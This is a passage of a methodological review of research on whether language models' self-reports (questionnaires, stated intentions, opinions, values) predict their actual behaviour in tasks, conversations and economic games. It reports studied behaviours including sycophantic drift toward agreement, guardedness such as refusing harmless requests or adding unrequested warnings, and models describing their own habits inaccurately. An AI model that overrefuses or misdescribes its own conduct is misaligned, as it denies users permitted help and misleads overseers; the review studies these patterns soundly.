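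### Asking about the behaviour itself

Wicker had similarly found that people's broad attitudes predicted single acts poorly, and psychologists responded in part by asking about the act itself. Kocielnik and colleagues did the same with 11 models and four of the earlier tasks. They based their questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict what they do and depend on attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control. For the card game, they asked whether a model intended "to flip cards carefully" rather than whether it was generally cautious.

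When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as intentions do in people (a correlation of around .47). The average correlation was .40 for three of the tasks: .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for the card game. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. The low figures in *The Personality Illusion* therefore result partly from asking about the wrong thing.

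In the bias task, the correlation was negative instead (−.59). Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. This reading is generous, since anyone using the questionnaire to find unbiased models would do worse than if there were no correlation. Individual models also differed greatly, from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

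When a model completes a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation, its answers are still in the context window when it starts the task. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each questionnaire in two opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and found that models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked to evaluate. The questionnaire thus influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict, much as the essay influenced GPT-4o's ratings of Putin.

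When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer linked to their sycophancy but were still linked to their bias and honesty. Bias scores were almost the same from one conversation to the next, honesty scores were partly stable, and sycophancy scores were not stable. A questionnaire cannot predict behaviour that changes with each new conversation, so researchers should check that a behaviour is stable before testing whether self-reports predict it.

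### Reliability and validity

A measure can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong. A questionnaire can fail in the same way if a model gives consistent answers that have little to do with its behaviour.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two questionnaires about values, one long and one short, and two about personality, also one long and one short. They ranked each model's values and traits from strongest to weakest. The rankings from the long and short questionnaires correlated .74 for values and .77 for personality.

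To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, which linked the replies to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. Rankings based on these probabilities correlated only .11 to .31 with the questionnaires. People's questionnaire answers did help to predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures overlap.

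Questionnaire items tend to reveal what they measure. A model that recognises an item as about conscientiousness can answer as a well-behaved assistant would, and do the same for every other item on the topic. When Song and colleagues rewrote items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. High reliability may therefore show little more than that the model understands the questionnaire.

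One limit of this method is that the models chose among five replies written by other people or systems, and a model might seldom write any of these itself. Song and colleagues checked this by comparing the five with ten replies that each model generated. The most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15, so at least one was usually a plausible reply for the model.

### A questionnaire written for language models

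All these questionnaires use categories that psychologists developed to describe people. Models may have stable tendencies that "neuroticism" and "extraversion" describe poorly, such as refusing harmless requests or adding warnings nobody asked for. If so, a questionnaire about human traits might fail to predict a model's behaviour even if the model describes its own habits accurately.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this objection by writing 300 items about how language models behave, such as whether they give more background than the user requested. He gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, always in a new conversation. He then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 items in five groups. He named the groups responsiveness (adapting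 to the user), deference (withholding its own judgement), guardedness (refusing and being cautious), boldness (being original and opinionated) and verbosity (adding material that nobody asked for).

By the usual standards, the scales are very reliable. A model's scores from its first 15 runs and its last 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher. The items within each scale also agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93, where 1 is the maximum.

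To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 messages like those users send. One asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, and another for a thriller scene in which a character obtains a fake driving licence. Each model answered each message five times, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on five statements, one for each scale. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three judge models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored all 2,500 responses on the same statements, except that none scored models from its own developer.

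The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last two columns give the reliability of the human ratings and the correlation between self-report and human ratings, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
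| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

On average, self-reports correlated only .09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The human raters and the judge models agreed much better, at .51, so the models being rated must differ in ways that an observer can notice. Unlike the analysis by Han and colleagues, this one compares different models, so it doesn't depend on random variation between runs of one model.

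The clearest differences between the models' self-ratings and people's ratings were in guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations below the average of the 25 models, but people rated it 0.27 above average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself 0.32 below average, while people rated it 1.92 above, making it one of the most guarded models in the study by their ratings.

### Could unreliable ratings explain the gap?

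Human raters often disagree about whether a reply is guarded. This noise lowers any correlation between their ratings and the models' self-reports, even if the self-reports are accurate. Contreras estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. This gave a reliability of .62 for guardedness, while the self-reports had a reliability of about .98.

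The formula for unreliable measurement given earlier sets the highest correlation that could be observed if self-report and behaviour matched perfectly:

√(.98 × .62) ≈ .78

The observed correlation was −.14. Dividing it by the maximum gives the estimated correlation without noise:

−.14 / .78 ≈ −.18

Noise in the ratings therefore can't explain the lack of a correlation for guardedness. The ratings were reliable enough to show a correlation of up to .78, and correcting for noise only makes the slightly negative correlation a little more negative.

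For verbosity, the correction makes a big difference. The human ratings had a reliability of only .31, so the highest possible correlation was about .56. The observed correlation of .40 is 71% of that maximum. Verbosity is the partial exception to the general result. This seems plausible, because unrequested extras are easy to see and most developers probably have no strong reason to train models to deny them.

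But this exception, the correlation between models' self-rated verbosity and people's ratings of it, depends heavily on one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano. It rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it well below average. When recalculated from each model's published scores, the correlation is about .35 with GPT-5.4 Nano and .11 without it. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

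### What the new scales measure

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of the models' self-reports, since human trait words can no longer explain it. But the new scales may have problems of their own.

Within each scale, every item counts in the same direction. A model gets a high score for guardedness, boldness or verbosity by agreeing with the statements, and a high score for responsiveness or deference by disagreeing with them. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will therefore seem guarded, bold and verbose even if it isn't. Questionnaires normally correct for this by mixing items that count in opposite directions. Contreras wrote items of both kinds, but the factor analysis grouped them so that those in each scale all count in the same direction. He acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may make the scales look more consistent than they are.

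On the responsiveness scale, disagreeing with either of two nearly opposite items raises the score. One item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". The other describes following instructions exactly, even when a different approach would be better. A model that rejects both therefore appears especially responsive, which suggests that the scale partly measures a tendency to reject statements.

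The guardedness scale is also a poor match for the behaviour that people rated. Only six of its 16 items are about refusing requests or treating them as risky. Others are about being more accurate than agreeable, or keeping opinions out of an answer. A model could reasonably agree with all of these and still answer every question in full. The human ratings cover all 20 messages, including the one about crocodiles, which gives a model no reason to hold back. On the four messages meant to test caution, the correlation between self-report and human ratings rose to .35. With only six to nine ratings per model, this was not statistically significant, but a rise would be expected if the mismatch between questions and behaviour is part of the problem.

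Even the reliability of the self-reports depends on the format. In 60 of the 300 items, the model read about a situation and chose which of four replies it said it would give. These items covered the same 12 topics as the others, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). The figure of .98 shows that a model gives the same answers to the same items, but not that it describes itself the same way when the question changes, which was already a problem in the study by Ai and colleagues.

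The study rules out human vocabulary as the whole explanation, but a poor questionnaire could still explain the result. A stricter study would ask each model about a narrow habit, such as "When a user asks for a scene involving a crime, I leave out practical details", and then count how often the model leaves them out. It could use Kocielnik and colleagues' approach to produce the questions and Contreras's approach to compare many models in separate conversations.

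### Why judge models may agree with self-reports

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only judge models would have concluded that this scale was fairly valid. If the difference is real, it matters because many studies of agents rely on judge models, which are cheaper than human raters.

A simple preference for long or neatly formatted replies does not seem to explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings, which rose to .67 when Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. He suggests that training gives language models a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model might use this idea to describe itself, and a judge might use it to rate others, while people look for something else. The oddities of the responsiveness scale make this explanation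 harder to assess. Perhaps more capable models both reject crude statements about themselves and write replies that judges like, which would produce the same correlation.

Contreras cautions that although the difference between .53 and .18 is statistically significant (*P* = .04), he ran only one such test, didn't correct for the number of scales, and had only 25 models, some of them closely related. He also asked whether a single underlying quality could explain all three measures. If so, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with so few models this could be chance. An earlier version of the analysis had seemed to rule out a single quality, but it had mistakenly averaged together items that ran in opposite directions. Correcting this error weakened the result.

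Another reason for caution is that the judge ratings listed for each model in the appendix don't reproduce the main results. For responsiveness, they correlate about .24 with the self-reports listed there and .10 with the human ratings, instead of the reported .53 and .59. The listed judge ratings have surprisingly large margins of error, so they may come from a smaller set of samples. Contreras has released his data and code, so other researchers can check which figures are right.

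## Opinions stated in a survey compared with conduct in conversation

A single opinion is easier to check than the general habits Contreras asked models about, because a researcher can have an agent discuss the same topic with someone else and see whether it defends the view it gave. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) did this with thousands of agents in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*. They found that agents with similar opinions agree more than agents with different ones, but that two agents who share a dislike appear to agree far less than two who share a liking. They take such results as evidence that agents are only superficially consistent.

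The result about shared dislikes probably reflects the judge model more than the agents. Mooney and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 with a different judge and different agent models, and the main figures changed greatly.

### From survey answers to a score

Each agent's persona specifies an age group, gender, US region, type of area (such as rural or suburban) and level of education, which gives 960 combinations. Some agents also receive a stance on the topic. For immigration, a mild version is "You are a conservative Republican", while a strong version describes the agent's beliefs about immigrants. The nine topics range from taxes and free healthcare to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi.

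The agent first answers a survey alone. It rates a statement such as "Immigration is a benefit to our country" from 1 (absolute disagreement) to 5 (absolute agreement), then answers nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it. Mooney and colleagues call these self-reported preference and openness scores, together with the stance instruction in the prompt, the agent's "latent profile", although none of the three is hidden inside the agent.

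The program then pairs agents with various profiles. One agent opens by asking whether the other thinks the statement is true, and each speaks up to five times. A judge model reads at most the last three remarks from each agent and rates the agents' agreement from 1 to 5. Its instructions include five scored examples and a rule to give a 3 if both agents list pros and cons without taking a strong stance.

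In one pair in the revised paper, both agents oppose immigration. Their preferences match, so they should score near 5. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gives them 2, 1, 1 and 1 as the conversation proceeds. Only the last score enters the analysis, so the study records them as disagreeing completely.

Mooney and colleagues compare each agent's behavior in conversation with its own survey answers. A comparison with human data wouldn't show whether agents act on their stated views, because an agent can give the same survey answers as the person it represents and then abandon them in conversation, or give different answers and act on them. If an agent says it dislikes sweet drinks, it should normally turn down a can of soda, whatever a real person with the same background would do. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so they look at averages over many pairs rather than at single agents.

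The survey statement and the opening question are almost identical, so the attitude and behaviour being tested are much better matched than a personality trait and a card game. But as in the study by Han and colleagues, the survey and the conversation are separate, so random variation in the rating weakens the link between the rating and the conversation.

### The six tests

The earlier version of the paper reports detailed results for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and results from six tests on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, except when the agents were built on that model.

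| What a consistent pair should do | Result with Qwen2.5-7B | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Agree less as their preferences move apart | They did | All passed |
| Disagree, when preferences are opposite, as strongly as like-minded pairs agree | Average score 3.6, where 1.8 was expected | None passed |
| Agree as much when both rate the statement 1 as when both rate it 5 | 0.62 points less | None passed |
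| Agree equally on every topic if their preferences are the same | On the most contentious topics, 11 of 15 combinations of preferences differed from neutral topics | Most failed |
| Agree more if they are more open | They did | All passed |
| Agree least, among opponents, when neither is open | Only 6 of 28 combinations agreed more than the least open pairs | Most failed |

The statistical design of the tests partly explains which ones the models pass. The first and fifth tests require only some correlation in the right direction, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. The second test requires two distributions of scores to be indistinguishable, so with the same amount of data even a small difference causes a failure. The published proportions imply at least 4,900 conversations between agents with equal preferences. The size of each effect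 is therefore more informative than the summary "All models pass the surface tests and fail the deep ones".

The revision covers nine models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Average agreement now falls from 3.76 to 1.90 as preferences diverge. Pairs of agents that like the same thing average 4.8, while pairs that dislike the same thing average only 2.6. Among pairs with the same preferences, agreement varies by up to 0.71 points depending on the topic. Telling agents to hold a firm position raises agreement by 0.20 even between opponents, where it should lower it.

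This last effect is small, and it may come from the choice of pairs. Agents may rate only some topics 1 or 5 when they have no stance instruction, but all nine when they have one. The two sets of opponents would then discuss different mixtures of topics, and the topic alone can shift the score by more than 0.20. Comparing pairs on the same topic would remove this explanation.

### Two judges, two kinds of agent

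The two versions of the paper report almost opposite behaviour. In the earlier one, agents "virtually never disagree", and fewer than 1% of all conversations score below 3. Mooney and colleagues suggested sycophancy as a cause of this agreement. In the revision, opponents average 1.90, which is close to complete disagreement.

The earlier version estimated how much disagreement was missing by assuming that opponents should score as far below 3 as like-minded pairs score above it. Like-minded pairs averaged about 4.2, so opponents should have averaged about 1.8, but they averaged 3.6. In the revised version, like-minded pairs average 3.76, so opponents should average 2.24. They score slightly below that, so this method no longer finds any suppressed disagreement.

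Some of the change may come from the agents, since the two versions use different sets of models. But the first judge almost never gave either of the bottom two scores, which is suspicious. At the end of one published conversation, one agent still calls taxes a burden and the other still insists that communities need them. They disagree politely, and a small judge model could easily score their politeness as agreement.

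Sometimes the agents end up saying the same thing without either being persuaded. In another conversation, the first agent argues that taxes pay for roads, schools and healthcare, and its partner replies that they don't seem to help much. The first agent then repeats this reply word for word, and the two go on exchanging identical statements that begin "I hear you, honey". A judge that reads only the last few statements would find perfect agreement. Mooney and colleagues removed the most repetitive conversations, about 4% of the total.

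Human readers rated how natural the simulated conversations sounded and how well each agent fitted its persona description. Naturalness averaged above 2 out of 3 but fell as the conversations went on, while persona fit stayed about the same. The persona ratings partly measured stereotypes. One annotator marked down a postgraduate in her twenties for saying she could barely make ends meet, because such a person "should be a genius". Neither set of ratings covers the agreement scores, on which all six tests depend. The paper includes only the five examples shown to the judge for those scores.

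### Do agents who share a dislike disagree?

Mooney and colleagues interpret the gap between 4.8 and 2.6 as a sign that agents treat negative opinions less consistently than positive ones. This interpretation doesn't fit several of the topics. One statement is "Spring is better than Fall", so an agent that loves Fall gives it a low rating. Two such agents both like Fall, but the study counts them as sharing a dislike because of the statement's wording. In the revised paper, the judge gives two agents who both prefer Fall a 2 four times in a row.

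The judge was asked to rate how much the two agents agree with each other, but it may instead be rating how much they agree with the claim under discussion. Each conversation opens with a question, such as whether immigration benefits the country. If both agents answer no, they agree with each other but disagree with the claim. A judge that confuses the two kinds of agreement would give these pairs low scores and give high scores to pairs who both answer yes.

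The two transcripts suggest that the low scores reflect the judge's mistakes rather than inconsistency in the agents, although two cases can't show how often this happens. Most models probably have a fairly favourable default view of immigration, so agents told to oppose it might soften their position and list advantages, which could lower their agreement somewhat. But the judge's instructions call for a 3 when both agents hedge, and the average for shared dislikes is 2.6. Many of these conversations must therefore have scored 1 or 2, which would be right only if one agent had changed sides.

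Researchers could easily improve the test by reversing the statement to "Fall is better than Spring" and keeping the agents the same. The autumn lovers would then share a liking instead of a dislike, and a jump in their score would show that the statement's wording was responsible. The judge could then read the same conversations with and without the opening question, which would show whether the problem came from the judge or from how agents respond to the question. People could also score a few hundred conversations, including many with a shared dislike.

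This kind of error would affect the first test too. The average of 3.76 for equal preferences combines pairs that share a liking, pairs that share a dislike and pairs in between. If the judge underrates the pairs that share a dislike, the published figures understate how closely agents follow their survey answers.

### A problem with the openness score

The tests of openness have a simpler flaw, which is that they score an agent by its number of "yes" answers to the nine questions, even though a yes to two of them indicates stubbornness. Those two ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with a friend or authority figure, and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A stubborn agent should answer yes only to these two and score 2, while an easily swayed agent should answer yes only to the other seven and score 7.

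A score of 0 therefore means that an agent answered no to everything, including whether it stands firm, not that it is stubborn. Yet the sixth test uses pairs in which both agents score 0 as its example of stubborn opponents, and counts it as incoherent that most other pairs agree less. Reversing the two items would show whether any of this result remains, and needs no new conversations. As with Contreras's scales, a habit of answering yes could also explain part of the overall correlation between openness and agreement.

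### The same discussion with people

Mooney and colleagues assume that equal preferences should produce equal agreement whatever the topic, and that people who disagree should say so as readily as people who agree. They base both assumptions on reasoning about consistency and did not run the procedure with human pairs. Two people who both rate taxes 4 may still disagree about which taxes and how high, whereas two people who both like beaches have less to argue about. People also tend to be polite to strangers, so they may voice disagreement less readily than agreement.

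*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a human comparison, though for a different measure. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four, each discussing one of 107 controversial statements. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote a short public post before each of three one-to-one chats with the other members, and then rated the statement again. The researchers then gave each agent one participant's background, initial rating and reasons, and first post, and had the agents continue the discussion.

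They used the change in standard deviation to measure how much the opinions within a group converged. A negative number means that the four opinions moved closer together. The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning, here further training on messages that people wrote in these discussions.

| | Public posts | Private ratings | Private ratings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.09 | −0.10 | |
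| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.22 |

People's opinions converged only slightly, while the agents' private ratings converged three to six times as much. The agents chose these ratings themselves, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model. A judge model scored the public posts. Its labels matched human ones about 90% of the time, and when humans scored 20 groups, the Llama agents also converged more than people. However, in a second split of the data, by topic, the Llama agents' public posts converged no more than people's.

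One participant distrusted mainstream news organisations and still called them very biased in the last round. The Llama agent representing this person said it had changed its mind and moved from 1 to 6, the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned version stayed at 1.

An agent can also lose its opinion because the prompt no longer contains it. When Chuang and colleagues removed the initial rating and first post from the memory of agents built on GPT-4o mini, the change in private ratings grew from −0.32 to −0.59, so keeping the stated opinion in memory reduced the drift but didn't stop it.

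### What pulls the agents together

Two agents' opinions can move closer without either agent influencing the other, because both can drift toward the model's default view. Suppose opinions run from −2 to +2, the agents start at opposite ends, and the default is +1. If each agent moves halfway to the default, they end at −0.5 and +1.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these influences in pairs of agents built on six models. Leaving out some terms, they modelled the change in an agent's opinion x in each round as

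change in x = α(y − x) + β(d − x) + γ(2 − x)

Here y is the partner's opinion, d is the model's default view and 2 is full agreement with the statement. The weights α, β and γ measure the influence of the partner, the influence of the default view and a tendency to agree with any statement. To tell the last two apart, the researchers used 12 statements, each in a normal and a negated form, such as "Vaccinations are necessary for public health" and the same sentence with "not". A tendency to agree raises both ratings, whereas a real opinion raises one and lowers the other.

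In most of the models, the default view had the largest effect and the partner had the second largest. This offers another explanation for the effect of topic in Mooney and colleagues' study. The same survey rating may be close to the model's default on one topic and far from it on another, so the agents will defend it more firmly on some topics than on others. It also means that convergence often shouldn't be called "sycophancy", since an agent that returns to its default isn't adapting to its partner's view.

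In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them end every message with a choice between options A and B, which avoided the need for a judge model. A program removed the choices before passing the messages on, so each copy saw only its partner's arguments. Over ten rounds, disagreement became less common.

The share of pairs in agreement roughly followed a simple rule. If a disagreeing pair has a probability b of agreeing in the next round, and an agreeing pair has a probability a of falling out again, the share in agreement after t rounds is

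b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

With made-up values of 10% for b and 5% for a, 54% of pairs agree after ten rounds, and the share levels off at 67%. But the analysis includes only conversations that began in disagreement, so agreement could only rise. Two agents that picked A or B at random would soon agree half the time. The rise is evidence of a tendency to agree only to the extent that it exceeds what random choice would produce.

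Simhi and colleagues also compared the internal activity of models that had switched to their partner's choice with that of models that had agreed from the beginning. The activity differed after the switch, but the difference shrank over the next few turns. They conclude that models express agreement before their internal representations fully reflect it. The difference could also arise because the context window of a model that has switched still contains its arguments for its original choice.

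Some measures of agreement can be high even when agents disagree. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports convergence of 0.88 after three rounds of debate between agents built on Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.89 after seven. The score reflects how similar the agents' final positions are in meaning. Two texts about the same tax can score high on such a measure even if one defends the tax and the other attacks it.

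### Larger models

Mooney and colleagues limit their revised conclusion to models of the size they tested, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of their comparison of shared likes and dislikes on a frontier model. There is more evidence about the drift towards agreement, but *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes most of it as qualitative.

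Brockers and colleagues found that opinions shifted less in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast than in the four open models, and that the opinions of paired Grok agents didn't move closer together at all. But Simhi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed much the same pattern as the three smaller models they tested.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, tested 22 model configurations as customers negotiating with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. They counted how often an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner, for example when a customer adopted the hotel's point of view. Depending on the model and setting, this happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, usually after seven or more turns. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lapsed almost as often as others (32.8% and 37.7%), and more reasoning effort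 made no difference. A judge model identified the lapses, and its labels matched those of human readers in 91.1% of the conversations they checked.

Size alone doesn't explain these rates. GPT-5 had the lowest average among the reasoning models, but Llama 3.1 had lower rates than many larger models at both 8 billion parameters (11.5%) and 70 billion (9.1%). Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training matters more, since developers train models mainly to talk to people and to play the helpful business rather than its customer. These rates can't be applied to Mooney and colleagues' tests, because losing a role in a negotiation is different from changing an opinion. A direct repeat of those tests on current models could do without the judge by having each agent privately rate the statement again after the conversation, in both its original and its reversed wording.

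## Stated beliefs and values compared with choices

Researchers can score some behaviour with little need for a judge model. If an agent has ten dollars and sends four to another player, they can read the number from its answer. Many such choices also come from games that economists have long run with people, so researchers can compare the agent's choices with human ones.

A mismatch between what an agent states and what it chooses shows a failure to act on a belief only if the statement is in the context window when the agent chooses. For example, an agent's prompt may state that older people send more money, yet the agent sends less as a 70-year-old than as a 25-year-old. When the statement and the choice come from separate conversations, as with many of the personality questionnaires, a mismatch shows only that one doesn't predict the other. This is the kind of failure seen when an agent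 forecasts that it will send $6 and then sends $3.

### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents to stand in for 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes) and a Big Five questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The program puts the whole interview transcript into the prompt, rather than using a memory stream, and instructs the model to imitate that person.

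The figures below come from a rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The error in the games is the average distance between the agent's choice and the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct | Big Five correlation | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone (most common answer, or average choice) | 59.3% | | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | .73 | 0.27 |
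| Interview | 69.4% | .83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | .86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | .95 | 0.21 |

On attitudes, the interview closed almost half of the gap between the accuracy of agents given demographic details and people's own consistency (9.0 of 19.1 percentage points). In the games, the interview closed none of the gap, and no agent did meaningfully better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The agents had some room to improve, since people's own choices differed by only 0.21 from one session to the next.

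The interviews probably help with attitudes because people mention related facts and opinions. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how people act on them when money is involved. The agents also chose the option that earns the most money more often than people did, and the interviews didn't correct this.

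Training a smaller model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly by having it give nearly everyone the same answer. (One answer for everyone can beat the average because the median, not the mean, minimises this kind of error.)

This study compares agents' choices with people's, not with the agents' own statements, so it measures neither kind of failure directly. An agent could follow its transcript and still choose differently from the person if people's descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to how they play. This seems quite likely, because people's broad attitudes are poor predictors of single acts. Asking human readers to predict the choices from the same transcripts would help show whether the transcripts lack the information or the model fails to use it.

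### Beliefs about players in the trust game

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared what models believe about different groups of people with how the models play members of those groups. They used the trust game, in which the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples this amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $4, the second receives $12. The first player then ends with $11 if the second returns $5, but only $6 if the second returns nothing, so sending more requires more trust.

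To find out what a model believes, the researchers asked it to act as a researcher and rank groups by how trusting they are, for instance groups with different political views. In one version, the model also saw the rules of the game. In another, it estimated how much money each group would send. In one sample answer, the average fell from $6.50 for extremely liberal people to $3.50 for extremely conservative ones. The model then played the game's first player as 50 different personas, and the program ranked the groups by how much they actually sent.

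The main measure of consistency is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. If the top two of four groups swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = .80. The table shows the median over nine attributes, such as age, education and openness.

| How the researchers asked for the belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
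|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trust, without the rules | .80 | .49 | .80 |
| Ranking by trust, with the rules | .40 | .50 | .40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | .83 | .50 | .00 |

Explaining the game didn't improve consistency, and for two of the models it halved the median. Estimates in dollars were much too high for some attributes. The researchers also compared the share of the variation in payments that each attribute was expected to explain with the share it did explain. For openness, all three models overestimated this share by more than 50 percentage points.

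Mannekote and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically inconsistent, but the correlations are too rough to show how inconsistent they are. US citizenship has only two groups, so ρ must be 1 or −1, and a random order would give 1 half the time. Three other attributes have only three groups. Family background has six, with about eight personas in each. If an attribute barely affects payments, the order of the group averages is mostly chance.

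These rankings are predictions about people in general. A model could correctly predict how conservatives play and still role-play a conservative poorly. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people asked to play such roles would follow their own beliefs more closely.

### Putting the belief in the prompt

The researchers came closer to testing whether agents act on a belief when they added rankings to the game prompt. Some agents received the model's own ranking, and others received an altered version that correlated .80 or .20 with the original. The table shows how closely the agents' play followed the ranking in the prompt, or the model's own ranking where the prompt had none.

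| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .40 | .50 | .40 |
| The model's own | .00 | .80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | .08 | .30 | −.14 |
| Heavily altered | .14 | .20 | .40 |

Both Llama models followed their own beliefs more closely when the prompt included those beliefs, while Gemma no longer followed its own at all. None of the models followed the altered rankings well. Stating a theory in the prompt may therefore not be enough for researchers who want to simulate a population that fits it.

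The wording of the prompt may explain part of this failure. The published sample prompt describes some groups as "more interpersonal trusting" than others and doesn't mention money. For family background it calls the groups "1s", "2s" and so on, so an agent couldn't tell which one it belonged to. It also lists every attribute at once, so an agent in the most trusting age group but the least trusting political group gets two conflicting statements and can't follow both. Testing one belief at a time, and stating it in dollars, would remove these problems.

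### Forecasting one's own play

In a further experiment, agents predicted how much they would send in each of six rounds, and then played them. The second player always returned up to a fixed amount of $1, $3 or $5. The average difference between the predicted amount and the amount sent generally grew for later rounds, except for Llama 3.1 8B against the players who returned up to $3 or $5.

This tests whether agents can predict their own behaviour, but the agent had different information when forecasting than when playing. The forecasting prompt describes the other player's strategy, while the published playing prompt gives only the history of earlier rounds. An agent may therefore have forecast how it would treat a player whose strategy it knew, then played against one whose strategy it had to infer.

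Some of the forecasts also make little sense. Against a player who returns up to $5, the best choice is to send $2 every round, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. One published forecast instead has the agent sending $0, $3, $3, $0, $0 and $0. If the agent's play is equally erratic, even a good forecaster would struggle to predict it.

People aren't perfectly predictable either. When people repeated their choices two weeks later, Park and colleagues found a difference of 0.21, which would be $2.10 in a ten-dollar game. Repeating a choice isn't the same as predicting one, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much error to expect. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a cleaner test of self-prediction, in which researchers show the model the exact item they use to measure its behaviour and ask it to predict its own outcome.

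### Stated values and written actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings (12 countries times 11 topics), for a total of 7,392 cases. In each case, the model stated how far it agreed with the value and separately chose between two descriptions of actions, one written to express the value and the other to reject it.

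The main result, an "alignment rate" between .18 and .56, makes the models look very inconsistent. But this is an F1 score, which ignores every case in which a model agrees with a value and also chooses the action that expresses it:

F1 = 2 × both disagree / (2 × both disagree + mismatches)

Suppose a model agrees in both tasks in 75 of 100 cases, disagrees in both in 10, and gives mismatched answers in 15. Its match rate is 85%, but its F1 score is only 20/35, or .57. The tested models gave mismatched answers in 14% to 19% of cases. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches, but GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 score.

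However, the share of matching answers somewhat overstates the models' consistency. Models agree with most of the values, so many answers would match by chance. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks, and its answers in one were unrelated to its answers in the other, about 63% would still match.

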